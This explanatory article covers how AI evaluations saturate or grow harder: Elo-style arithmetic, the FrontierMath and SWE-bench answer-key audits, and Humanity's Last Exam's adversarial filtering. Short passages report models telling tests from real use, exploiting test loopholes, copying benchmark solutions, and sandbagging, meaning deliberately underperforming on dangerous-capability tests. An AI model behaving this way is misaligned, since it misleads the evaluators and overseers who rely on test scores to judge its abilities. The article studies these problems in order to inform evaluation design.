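# Which AI evaluations get harder to pass as models improve

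## What it means for a test to get harder as models improve

An evaluation of an AI model is any procedure that measures what the model can do or how it behaves. An AI model is a program trained on large amounts of data, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, and the most capable models at a given date are called frontier models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, uses "evaluation" broadly, for assessments of a model's abilities, weaknesses and possible effects on the world, before or after release.

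A benchmark is an evaluation with a published procedure and a score, so that different people can run it on different models and compare results. A typical benchmark is a list of questions with an answer key, and the score is the share the model answers correctly. A model passes a single question by answering it correctly, but many benchmarks have no pass mark for the whole list. People who call a benchmark "beaten" usually mean that the best models now score close to the maximum.

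Benchmarks tend to saturate soon. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to each other, and to the ceiling, that it no longer separates them. (The ceiling is the highest score the test allows in practice, which can be below 100% if some answers in the key are wrong.) In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the best and fifth-best scores on each of 60 text benchmarks to see whether the gap was larger than chance error. They found high or very high saturation on 29. That count may include some benchmarks that are far from solved, because their index uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models clustered at 20% would register too. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and concede that it is often difficult to tell from saturation. If the test was a good one, saturation can also mean that models have mastered the skill.

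A saturated test is no use for comparing the models that saturated it, so people look for designs that get harder as models get better. That phrase has several meanings, which can be distinguished with simple arithmetic.

### One formula for exams and matches

Whether a model passes a question depends on how good the model is and how hard the question is. The simplest way to combine the two is to put both on one scale and look only at the difference:

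P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(ability − difficulty) / 400))

P is the chance that the model answers correctly. "Ability" is a number assigned to the model, and "difficulty" is a number assigned to the question. If they are equal, the exponent is zero, 10^0 is 1, and P is one half. The 10 and the 400 are conventions from chess that set the size of a point. When ability exceeds difficulty by 400 points, the odds of a correct answer are ten to one, or a 91% chance. When it exceeds difficulty by 200, the odds are about 3.2 to one, or 76%.

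In psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities, the formula is called the Rasch model and describes people answering exam questions. In statistics, it is called the Bradley–Terry model and compares competitors in pairs, so the opponent's ability replaces difficulty. Chess uses it in the Elo rating system, which adds a rule for updating a player's rating after each game. In Elo, P is the expected score, with a draw worth half a point. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) states that the Rasch and Bradley–Terry models are mathematically identical if one treats each attempt at a question as a match between solver and question. The Rasch model uses the number e in place of 10, so one unit on its scale equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points.

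The chess website Lichess has used this idea for years. Its *New Puzzles are here!* explains that every attempt at a puzzle counts as a game between the player and the puzzle. If the player solves it, the player gains rating points and the puzzle loses them, and the reverse happens if the player gets it wrong. After enough attempts, the puzzle has its own rating on a scale like the players'.

Researchers cannot observe ability or difficulty directly, so they record which models solved which questions and find the ability and difficulty values that best fit those results. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that the share of models that fail a question would be a poor substitute, because a question that stumps half of the weak models is easier than one that stumps half of the strong ones. They fitted the one-parameter formula to 25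 current benchmarks. For the benchmarks that do not require the model to act as an agent, they chose 12 models of very different strength so that they could distinguish these two kinds of question.

The formula doesn't account for guessing, which gives a model that knows nothing an expected score of 25% on questions with four options. More importantly, it describes a model's ability with one number, which can't capture everything the model is good at. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this limitation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where they fitted a similar formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. For example, Anthropic's Claude models tended to score higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one that uses images. One number is still enough to show what "harder" means.

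### A worked example

Suppose each generation of models gains 200 points in ability over the one before, and the first generation's ability matches the difficulty of the questions. Whether the test gets harder for later generations then depends on how the difficulty of the questions changes.

| Generation | Model's ability | Success if questions stay fixed | Success if questions gain 200 points each time | Success if questions gain 300 points each time |
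|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 1200 | 76% | 50% | 36% |
| 3 | 1400 | 91% | 50% | 24% |
| 4 | 1600 | 97% | 50% | 15% |
| 5 | 1800 | 99% | 50% | 9% |

In this example, models gain 200 points on a scale that measures both their ability and the difficulty of questions. If the questions stay fixed, the test gets easier for newer models, as is common with benchmarks. If the questions also gain 200 points, the test stays as hard as it was. The test gets harder only if the questions gain more than the models do, such as 300 points, so that a newer, better model is less likely to pass.

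A test whose difficulty keeps pace with models measures them better than one that pulls away from them. Suppose two models are 200 points apart. If a question sits halfway between them, the stronger model solves it 64% of the time and the weaker 36%, which is an easy difference to detect. If the question is 800 points below the weaker model, the figures are 99.7% and 99.0%, and the expected difference on a hundred such questions is less than one question. A question far above both models is similarly uninformative because both fail it. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, build their economic model of benchmarks on the property that a question distinguishes models best when its difficulty is close to their ability. A test that pulled away from models by 100 points a generation would therefore have a success rate of 1% after eight generations and be nearly as uninformative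 as a saturated one.

### Absolute and relative scores

A score of 76% on a fixed exam is an absolute score. It measures the model against a set standard, so it does not change when somebody releases another model. An Elo rating is a relative score, which depends on how other models perform.

Relative scores need care because the formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty. If every model and every question gained 200 points, no result would change. Researchers therefore have to fix one point on the scale and measure everything else from it. Xu and colleagues set one model's rating to 1500. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark of common-sense sentence puzzles, to zero.

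The column of the table where success stays at 50% has the same problem. Someone who saw only that column might conclude that models had stopped improving. The progress shows only when an old model is given the new questions. The first generation would solve about 1% of the questions written for the fifth. Matches between models hide progress even more completely. In a round-robin where every game shares out one point, the average score per game is one half however strong the players are, so the pool as a whole can never reach a maximum score. A competition can still stop separating its players if the best of them always draw. The drawback of matches is that they don't directly measure how good the winner is at anything outside the pool.

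Ho and colleagues plotted models and benchmarks on a common scale, and both model ability and benchmark difficulty have risen over time. Each benchmark in their framework has one fixed difficulty, so the rise in difficulty comes from people writing new, harder benchmarks. That rise is probably somewhat exaggerated, because so few models do well on the newest benchmarks that their difficulty is hard to estimate, and the estimates run high.

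### Four claims that people run together

The claim that an evaluation gets harder as models improve may mean that its questions or opponents improve along with the models. Of the four claims, this is the only one that the right-hand columns of the table describe. It requires a source of difficulty that keeps growing stronger, and human question-writers may not be one. Esposito and Zhang assume in their model that the cost of writing a question rises ever more steeply with its difficulty, because so few experts can write the hardest ones. They did not measure this, but if it is roughly right, human writers fall behind unless somebody keeps raising the budget. This makes it appealing to have models supply the opponents, as Kaggle Game Arena does, or the questions, as MathDuels does.

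Often the test is fixed and just starts out very hard. If the questions are 800 points above the first generation of models, the success rates over five generations are 1%, 3%, 9%, 24% and 50%. The test gets easier with each generation, even though it looks impossible to pass for the first couple, and four generations after the models reach 50% they will score 99%. FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, is a test of this kind.

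Room for higher scores on a benchmark helps only if its questions cover that range of difficulty. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only within a range of difficulty no wider than the largest gap between neighbouring questions, then in the worst case no number of repeat runs will reveal the improvement. They found large gaps in many of the 25 benchmarks they examined.

Two popular methods for making a fixed test last longer had little effect in the sample that Akhtar and colleagues studied. Benchmarks with secret questions were about as saturated as public ones, though the sample included only four secret benchmarks, so this is weak evidence. Benchmarks that ask for free-form answers did no better than multiple-choice ones, in a comparison between groups of similar size and age. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, but this is partly an artifact of the index,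 which divides the gap between models by an error that shrinks as the test grows. Expert-written benchmarks held up better than others of comparable age.

A stranger claim is that the trait being tested becomes rarer as models improve, so stronger models do worse on the same questions. Researchers call this inverse scaling, and the Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find examples. The formula cannot produce this result, because P always rises with ability, whatever the difficulty. If stronger models fail a question more often, the question measures something other than the ability that made them stronger on everything else, and a single scale for all tests doesn't work for that question.

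Finally, people may mean that the evaluation gets harder for evaluators to run, grade or trust. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, made this claim in the title of a November 2026 update. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Bengio and colleagues report the same trend for safety tests before release. Models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. The questions need not become any harder for the model, which may find a test easy even when its score is close to worthless to the people running it.

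### When a low score is the pass

Some evaluations are meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The developer hopes the model will fail at the task, and "passing" means that the testers can rule the ability out. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models could help novices make such weapons.

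The figures in the table's fixed-questions column reverse when the task is dangerous and the developer wants the model to fail. If the model's chance of success goes from 50% to 76%, 91%, 97% and 99%, its chance of failing, and so passing the test, goes from 50% to 24%, 9%, 3% and 1%. The test has become much harder to pass, although the questions stayed the same and each model did better on them than the last. This is ordinary progress described differently, and it should not count as evidence that somebody has designed a test that keeps up with models.

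The reversal also changes which errors matter. A model sandbags when it deliberately performs worse on an evaluation than it could, possibly to avoid further scrutiny or restrictions. On an ordinary benchmark, sandbagging only makes the model look weaker than it is, but on a test for dangerous abilities, it lets the model pass. A low score on such a test is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks those abilities if the model is capable of sandbagging.

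### Three questions to ask of any design

A test might get harder because it uses stronger opponents, better question-writers or longer tasks, or it might not get harder at all. Knowing which of these applies helps the reader identify which of the four claims is being made.

On an exam, whoever wrote the key decides the right answer, and in a game the rules determine it. Other tests may use a verifier, which is a program or model that checks answers, or a judge, which is a person or model that decides how good an answer is when no key exists. How answers are judged matters more as tests get harder, because once the questions are beyond the people or programs that check them, those checkers can't tell whether the key or the answer is wrong. A falling success rate may then come from bad questions.

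A test design's record with stronger models also matters, because the expectation that it would keep pace was a prediction about models that did not yet exist. Some designs have since been tried on several generations of models and others on hardly one, so a good record can be much stronger evidence for some designs than for others.

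## FrontierMath: a hard fixed exam and how it saturated

FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, released on 7 November 2024. By then, the standard mathematics benchmarks could barely separate the best models. More than 60 mathematicians wrote new, unpublished problems for FrontierMath, so no model could have learned the answers in training. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, by the Chinese technology writer henry (2026), describes three tiers in the first 300 problems. Tier 1 was about as hard as a mathematical olympiad, Tier 2 suited senior graduate students, and Tier 3 resembled the exploratory problems of early doctoral research.

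A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The model can reason and run Python code, using up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words). It then submits a short program that outputs its answer. Software compares that answer with the key, and nobody reads a proof. Most answers are large integers or complicated symbolic expressions, so a guess is almost certain to be wrong.

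People had good reasons to expect the exam to stay hard. The first models tested scored under 2%. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, looked at some of the research-level problems and called them extremely difficult. He thought AI might not be able to solve the hardest tier for several years.

The best score jumped to 24% with OpenAI's o3 model and stood at 40.7% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that this was close to the median forecast of 40%. Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score at 94% by September 2026. On the scale where 400 points mean ten-to-one odds, going from 2% to 94% is a gain of about 1,150 points in 22 months. That figure treats all the problems as equally hard and includes some gains from corrections to the answer key.

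Models passed typical human performance early in this rise in scores. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT in which about forty strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts split into eight teams. Each team had four and a half hours and internet access to work on 23 of the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the average team, but the teams together solved more questions than it did.

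### Tier 4

Epoch AI added a fourth tier in July 2025, when models trained to reason at length before answering had begun to make progress on the first three. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of it. Each spent a few weeks on a small research project in their own field, then turned the result into one question whose answer software could check. At launch, the best score on the 50 problems was about 5%. Across all their attempts, the models had solved three problems, and those solutions relied on correct but unjustified assumptions. Epoch AI wrote on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

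Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems left after a revision. Astra also solved the last problem that no model had solved. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. A test that checks only final answers can't show whether a model used a shortcut or understood the problem.

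OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which is awkward when an OpenAI model has the top score. On the original Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, solved eight problems over two runs, five of which were among the 20 withheld. If access made no difference, about three of the eight would be expected to be withheld problems, so this small sample gives no sign that access helped. A model that gets only one private problem wrong must also be solving problems that its developer never saw.

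### When the answer key is wrong

If the answer key is wrong on a fifth of the questions, a model that solves everything correctly scores 80%. As models improve, their scores bunch up just below that level, and anyone who trusts the key will conclude that the last fifth of the questions is too hard for the models. This false ceiling can make a test look difficult long after models have mastered it.

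Epoch AI first estimated that 7% of FrontierMath's problems contained errors. OpenAI then found more errors than expected while testing its models, and Epoch AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to search for suspect problems. In a notice of 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that about a third of the problems had been flagged for fatal errors. Mathematicians reviewed the problems one by one. In the second version of the exam, released on 12 June, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

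A problem can have errors in its question, answer key or grading program. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two faulty problems found in January 2026. One had a faulty grader, and fixing it showed that five versions of OpenAI's models had already solved the problem. The other was misstated, so Epoch AI corrected it and reran the stronger models, two of which solved it. Each problem was worth about two percentage points on a set of 48.

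The audit also changes how to read an earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), in which a researcher ran GPT-5 on the first three tiers 32 times to see how many problems it could ever solve. A single run solved 29%. A second run added about five points, but going from 16 runs to 32 added only 1.5, for a total of 46%. Including every other run Epoch AI had on file, from any model, raised the share of problems solved at least once to 57% (165 of 290). The researcher guessed that endless repetition would not get past 70%, allowed for errors in another 10% of the problems, and concluded that the remaining 20% or so were probably out of reach of the models of the day.

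Errors in the answer key may explain much of that plateau. If a third of the 290 problems had fatal errors, about 97 were flawed, and only 125 had never been solved. It is uncertain how many of the flawed problems were among those 125, because a model can match a wrong key by making the same mistake as the problem's author. But a model that keeps giving the right answer to a problem with a wrong key is marked wrong on every run, so the flattening curve was weak evidence that the remaining problems were hard.

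Coding benchmarks have false ceilings too. SWE-bench and its successors give a model real bug reports and feature requests from software projects, then run hidden tests on its code changes. Those tests serve as the answer key, but the projects' developers wrote them to check one particular solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all of which the o3 model often failed, and found flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests imported a function called get_annotation. The task description never mentioned that name, so a correct solution that used a different one failed.

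That share of 138 is 82 tasks, so even a perfect programmer could score only about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and a reader who did not know about the broken tests would have attributed the slowdown to the models.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too, as it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspect. Investigators working with AI agents judged 200 tasks broken, and a separate panel, with five software engineers for each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true figure could be higher, since nobody checked the unflagged tasks as closely.

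Some faults make tasks easier, because tests that are too thin let incomplete fixes pass. The two reviews found this in 4% and 9% of tasks. The remaining faults, such as tests that demand unstated details, affect 23% to 25% of tasks. If correct solutions failed all of these tasks, the highest possible score would be about 75% to 77%, yet the best model scored 80.3%. Models must therefore pass some tests that they could not fairly pass from the task description alone. They may infer what the tests require from the surrounding code, or they may have seen the answer.

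Some evidence supports the second explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' code histories. In the audit of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a different full audit, which found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. If 15% is correct, a score of 80.3% would need no special explanation.

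A broken answer key therefore lowers scores and distorts comparisons, because it penalises a model that solves the task as written and favours one that remembers the original solution. These errors became easier to find as models improved. Reviewers of both FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro used models for the first pass, and OpenAI says such checks would have been too costly or impractical at this scale not long ago.

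### Measuring saturation across 60 benchmarks

FrontierMath had secret questions, expert authors and free-form answers, three features people commonly recommend for making a benchmark last. Akhtar and colleagues' study of 60 text benchmarks is the broadest attempt to test whether such features work.

Their index measures how close together the leading models' scores are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let s₁ be the best score, s₅ the fifth best, and n the number of questions:

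error = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / error

S = e^(−R²)

The error is an estimate of how much two scores could differ by chance. R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by that error, and S is close to 1 when R is small.

If the best model scores 95% on a benchmark of 400 questions and the fifth-best scores 93%, the error is √(0.1126/20), or about 0.075, where 20 is the square root of 400. Dividing the gap of 0.02 by this error gives R = 0.27, and S is 0.93. If the scores are 60% and 40% instead, the error is about 0.155, R is 1.29 and S is 0.19. Akhtar and colleagues label an S of 0.7 or above high and 0.9 or above very high. Of the 29 benchmarks at 0.7 or above, 14 were at 0.9 or above.

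Using the square root of n is debatable. An ordinary standard error would divide by n, but the benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would then almost never count as saturated. The square root is a compromise that treats 400 questions as if they were 20. With all 400 counted, the first example's S falls from 0.93 to 0.24, which moves it from very high saturation to low. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change across the whole sample, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band, although their order hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). The ranking is therefore much more trustworthy than the headline finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated.

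Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation, but the effect of age was modest. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. If more than four in ten benchmarks saturate within two years, most saturation happens early, and FrontierMath's 22 months were not unusual.

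S depends on the number of questions. The same scores of 95% and 93% give S = 0.93 on 400 questions but 0.70 on 10,000. The drop partly reflects a real advantage, because a longer test can detect a smaller difference, but more questions of the same difficulty don't give a stronger model anything new to fail.

Differences in age may also explain other apparent patterns. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were on average 33 months old, compared with 49 for English-only ones. Benchmarks with documented faults, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, were more saturated than the rest, but they were also 20 months older. Faults may speed up saturation, or people may find more faults in tests they have used for years. Expert-written benchmarks looked more durable than crowdsourced ones, but the crowdsourced ones were older on average. Akhtar and colleagues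 did compare tests of similar ages, and they named ARC-AGI, a series of abstract visual puzzles, as an expert-written benchmark that had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure. By September 2026, however, five models scored between 97.5% and 98.5% on its first version, according to OpenAI.

The study's four private benchmarks are too few to show whether secrecy helps prevent saturation. About half of all benchmarks are saturated, so two of the four should be saturated if secrecy has no effect, and one if it halves the risk. Even if secrecy has no effect, all four would be unsaturated by chance about 7% of the time. The finding that free-form answers don't help prevent saturation is better supported, because it is based on 28 multiple-choice or similar benchmarks and 31 open-ended ones.

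FrontierMath suggests a simpler reason to doubt that secrecy makes a test last: a model can learn enough mathematics to solve a problem it has never seen. Secrecy still makes a high score more trustworthy because it prevents contamination, which is a real danger. OpenAI's researchers got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce parts of SWE-bench Verified's tasks or solutions from memory.

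The five best FrontierMath Tier 4 scores in OpenAI's September comparison range from 73.2% to 97.6%. With 41 problems, that gives S = 0.18, which counts as low saturation on the index. But OpenAI and Epoch AI both call the tier saturated. They mean that the best model solves nearly every problem, whereas the index measures how far apart the top five models are. Tier 4 could still rank models weaker than Astra, but it could no longer show how much better a new model was. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is closer to saturated in both senses, with all six models in the same comparison scoring between 92.6% and 96.0%.

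### What to give up

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?*, published in May 2026, a month before the corrected version came out, argues that exams like FrontierMath are obsolete. These classic benchmarks share four features: questions consist only of text, answers are easy to grade, an expert can finish a task within hours, and human experts do better than models. The essay recommends giving up at least one of these features, although doing so takes more time and money.

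The easiest way to make an evaluation harder is to use tasks that go beyond text. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models at which step of the manual each part first appears. The best models scored around 40% on this task, which people seem to manage in well under half an hour. Evaluations could also use longer tasks, such as playing many card games in a row and learning from one to the next, or writing a C compiler that performs as well as the ones people use. For work that is hard to grade, evaluators can use a field's existing judges. For example, the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the human contestants'.

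To test whether models can do things that human experts can't, evaluators can use unsolved mathematics problems or optimisation tasks, such as making a numerical program run faster. An optimisation task may have no known top score, so models can keep improving their scores after they reach the human level.

A test with pictures or longer tasks may still be a fixed exam that starts out harder. If so, its scores will rise as FrontierMath's did. Giving up one ingredient may delay saturation only briefly. The essay suggested that ARC-AGI and other tests based on video games fit its advice. Four months later, in September, OpenAI reported 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, using its own software setup, against 30.2% for Claude Opus 5.

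Even so, evaluators have largely moved away from short questions with answers that are easy to check. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes version 5.0 of an index that combines nine evaluations, and it lists 14 others as "legacy". The retired tests include GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, MATH-500 and AIME 2025, which all consist of such questions. Most of the nine current tests let the model use tools, and several involve a piece of work, such as changing the code of a real software project or producing files for an office task. AA-Briefcase, which is tied for the largest weight in the index, rates models by comparing their work in pairs.

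Tests on the legacy list aren't necessarily saturated. Several were replaced by newer versions: FrontierCode 1.1 by 2.0, Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 4.0, and CritPt by the hard subset of its second version. Humanity's Last Exam, built from questions chosen because models failed them, is also on the list, although the best score in OpenAI's September comparison was only 65%. Its replacement, a 1,000-question version called HLE-Diamond, still uses short answers that a model can check against a key.

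## Humanity's Last Exam: questions chosen because models fail them

The mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath relied on their own sense of what would be hard. Another way to build a hard exam is adversarial filtering, in which several current models attempt each proposed question. If they answer it correctly, the writer revises or drops it. Otherwise, other people check that the question is clear and the writer's answer is correct.

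The questions left after filtering are sure to be difficult for the models used to filter them. Like FrontierMath's questions, they don't change once chosen, so the organisers would have to keep filtering with newer models to raise the difficulty.

### From HellaSwag to Dynabench

An early filtered test, SWAG (2018), asked models to pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Rowan Zellers and his co-authors filtered it with the fairly weak language models of the time. Two months later, Google's BERT scored 86.3%, close to the human score of 88%.

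*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) then used BERT as the filter. Each question gives the start of a scene and four endings, three of them written by a language model. The researchers trained BERT to tell human endings from machine-written ones, replaced the machine-written endings it detected with ones it missed, and repeated this until its accuracy stopped falling. People scored 95.6% on the finished test and BERT scored 47.3%, where guessing would give 25%. RoBERTa, a better-trained version of BERT, reached about 85% within the year. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 95.3%, about the same as people. HellaSwag took almost four years to saturate, but most of the improvement came in the first few months.

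*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2020) collected questions over three rounds from people trying to make a model fail. The task was natural language inference (NLI), deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. Each writer composed a statement, saw the model's answer immediately, and tried again if the model was right. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model, partly on the new questions, and asked the writers to beat that one.

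The later rounds were harder. A RoBERTa model trained on all the data scored 73.8% on the first round's test questions, 48.9% on the second's and 44.4% on the third's, where guessing gives about 33%. However, the second and third rounds kept questions that RoBERTa models had answered wrongly, so these models were bound to do badly there. Google's ST-MoE-32B reached about 75% on the third round in early 2022, a little over two years after the test appeared.

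Facebook's AI lab built Dynabench, a website launched in September 2020, to keep such rounds going indefinitely. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) describe a plan in which anyone could try to fool the best current models, and a new round would begin whenever models caught up. The site opened with four tasks, including inference and hate speech detection. It collected a fourth round of inference questions, but developers kept reporting scores on the original three. MLCommons, an industry group, took over the platform in 2022. No endless series of rounds became a standard benchmark.

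### One very large round

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) applied the method once, on a much larger scale. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, released it in January 2025. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, their 2026 article in *Nature*, explains that they created HLE because models already scored above 90% on popular benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

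According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, nearly 1,000 experts from over 500 institutions contributed questions. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship to anyone whose question they accepted. Questions had to be too hard for models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, according to Scale AI. The models had to fail questions with an exact answer and do no better than chance on multiple-choice questions.

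Contributors made more than 70,000 submissions, and the models failed about 13,000 of them. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field scored these questions and suggested improvements, then organisers and experts chose the final set in a second review. The organisers then ran a bounty programme for errors and removed questions that models could answer only through an easy web search. The finished exam has 2,500 public questions across dozens of subjects. About 24% are multiple choice, and 14% require reading an image. The organisers also keep a private set of questions to detect models that have learned the public ones.

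*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0% on the finished exam. These scores are a poor guide to how the models would do on expert questions in general, because the organisers chose questions that a group of models including these two had failed. About 81% of submissions had failed to stump that group.

The selection also distorts a second headline result, the models' overconfidence. Each model stated how confident it was in its answer, and Scale Labs took the large gap between high confidence and low accuracy as strong evidence that all the models make things up. But a perfectly calibrated model is right on 80% of the questions where it states 80% confidence. If the organisers keep only the questions it missed, it will be 80% confident and 0% correct on those. Some of the overconfidence was surely real, since the models could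 have declined to commit themselves on obscure questions, but HLE can't show how much, at least for the models used to filter the questions.

### Wrong answers

FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, noticed odd answers when it tested an agent on HLE and asked experts to check the biology and chemistry questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers, with a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points.

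One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of terrestrial matter, and the official answer was oganesson. Researchers have made only five atoms of oganesson. Chemists expect it to be a solid, and some doubt that it would behave like a noble gas. This is a trick question, and radon would have been a defensible answer. FutureHouse blamed the incentives, because writers earned money and authorship for questions that models failed, while reviewers did not have to verify a question's reasoning in full if that would take more than five minutes.

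Phan and colleagues responded with a new review of biology, chemistry and health questions and put expert disagreement at about 18%. The figure would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, so the dispute is largely about how many dissenters to require. They also argued that experts often disagree on hard questions, as physicians do about complex cases. That is a fair point about medicine, but it means the exam marks models wrong for siding with one group of experts against another.

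A later check of the whole exam found problems well beyond biology and chemistry. Experts judged 668 of the 2,500 questions correct, repaired 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised exam. That gain is modest given the number of repairs, so many of the flaws probably didn't affect whether a model's answer was marked correct.

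Filtering out questions that models answer correctly concentrates errors. Suppose that 5% of HLE's 70,000 submissions, or 3,500 questions, had a wrong answer key. Models would rarely match a wrong key, so nearly all 3,500 would pass the filter. Since only 13,000 submissions passed in total, errors would rise from 5% of submissions to about 27% of the questions that reached the reviewers. A stronger filter would raise that share further, because it would remove more of the good questions and leave the bad ones in place.

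Data from Adversarial NLI fit this account. In the first round, writers seemed to fool the model in about 30% of their attempts, and other people confirmed the writer's answer in 18% of all attempts. Against the stronger models of the second and third rounds, the apparent rate was about 17% and the confirmed rate 8% to 9%. Checkers upheld 62% of the apparent successes against the weakest model and just under half against the stronger ones. Nie and colleagues had people check every apparent success, which is much easier for a short statement about a paragraph than for a research question in chemistry.

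### Scores in 2026 and HLE-Diamond

Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. The best models were then scoring around 40% without tools such as web search. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 56.8% in April 2026, so the forecast was a few months early. By the autumn, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 61.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 59.1%. The top score on Scale Labs' leaderboard is lower, at 54.8%, which could reflect different models, settings or graders.

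Tools raise scores, though by less than they used to. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 40.0% without tools and 53.1% with them. Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. Scores with web search are also harder to interpret, because HLE's questions and answers are public and a model might find them.

HLE-Diamond is a shorter, refined version from the same two organisations. When Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted it in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%, all without tools. Opus 5.5's score is almost seven points higher than on the full exam. Cleaner answer keys or a different mix of questions could explain the difference.

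HLE-Diamond's questions are split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. The two leading models, Opus 5.5 and Astra, both scored 78% on the reasoning half, but on the knowledge half Opus 5.5 scored 58% and Astra 50%. Because a model can work out a proof it has never seen but not an arbitrary fact, selecting questions that models miss will tend to favour obscure facts. This may keep an exam difficult for longer without making it a better test of anything people care about.

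### A handicap for the filter models

Two equally good models, A and B, might each answer half of 1,000 questions correctly, with no connection between their mistakes. If the organisers filter with A, they keep the 500 questions that A missed, so A scores zero on the exam and B scores 50%. Real models share many mistakes, so the gap would be smaller, but filtering always biases the exam against the model used as the filter.

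Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* by filtering existing test sets with 18 different models in turn. Stronger filters produced harder tests, but the ranking of models was unstable and depended heavily on which model had done the filtering. Filtering also kept too many questions on which human annotators disagreed, so comparisons between models depended on the most disputed answers. In smaller experiments on Adversarial NLI and another test with human writers, the filter model's score again fell more than the other models' scores.

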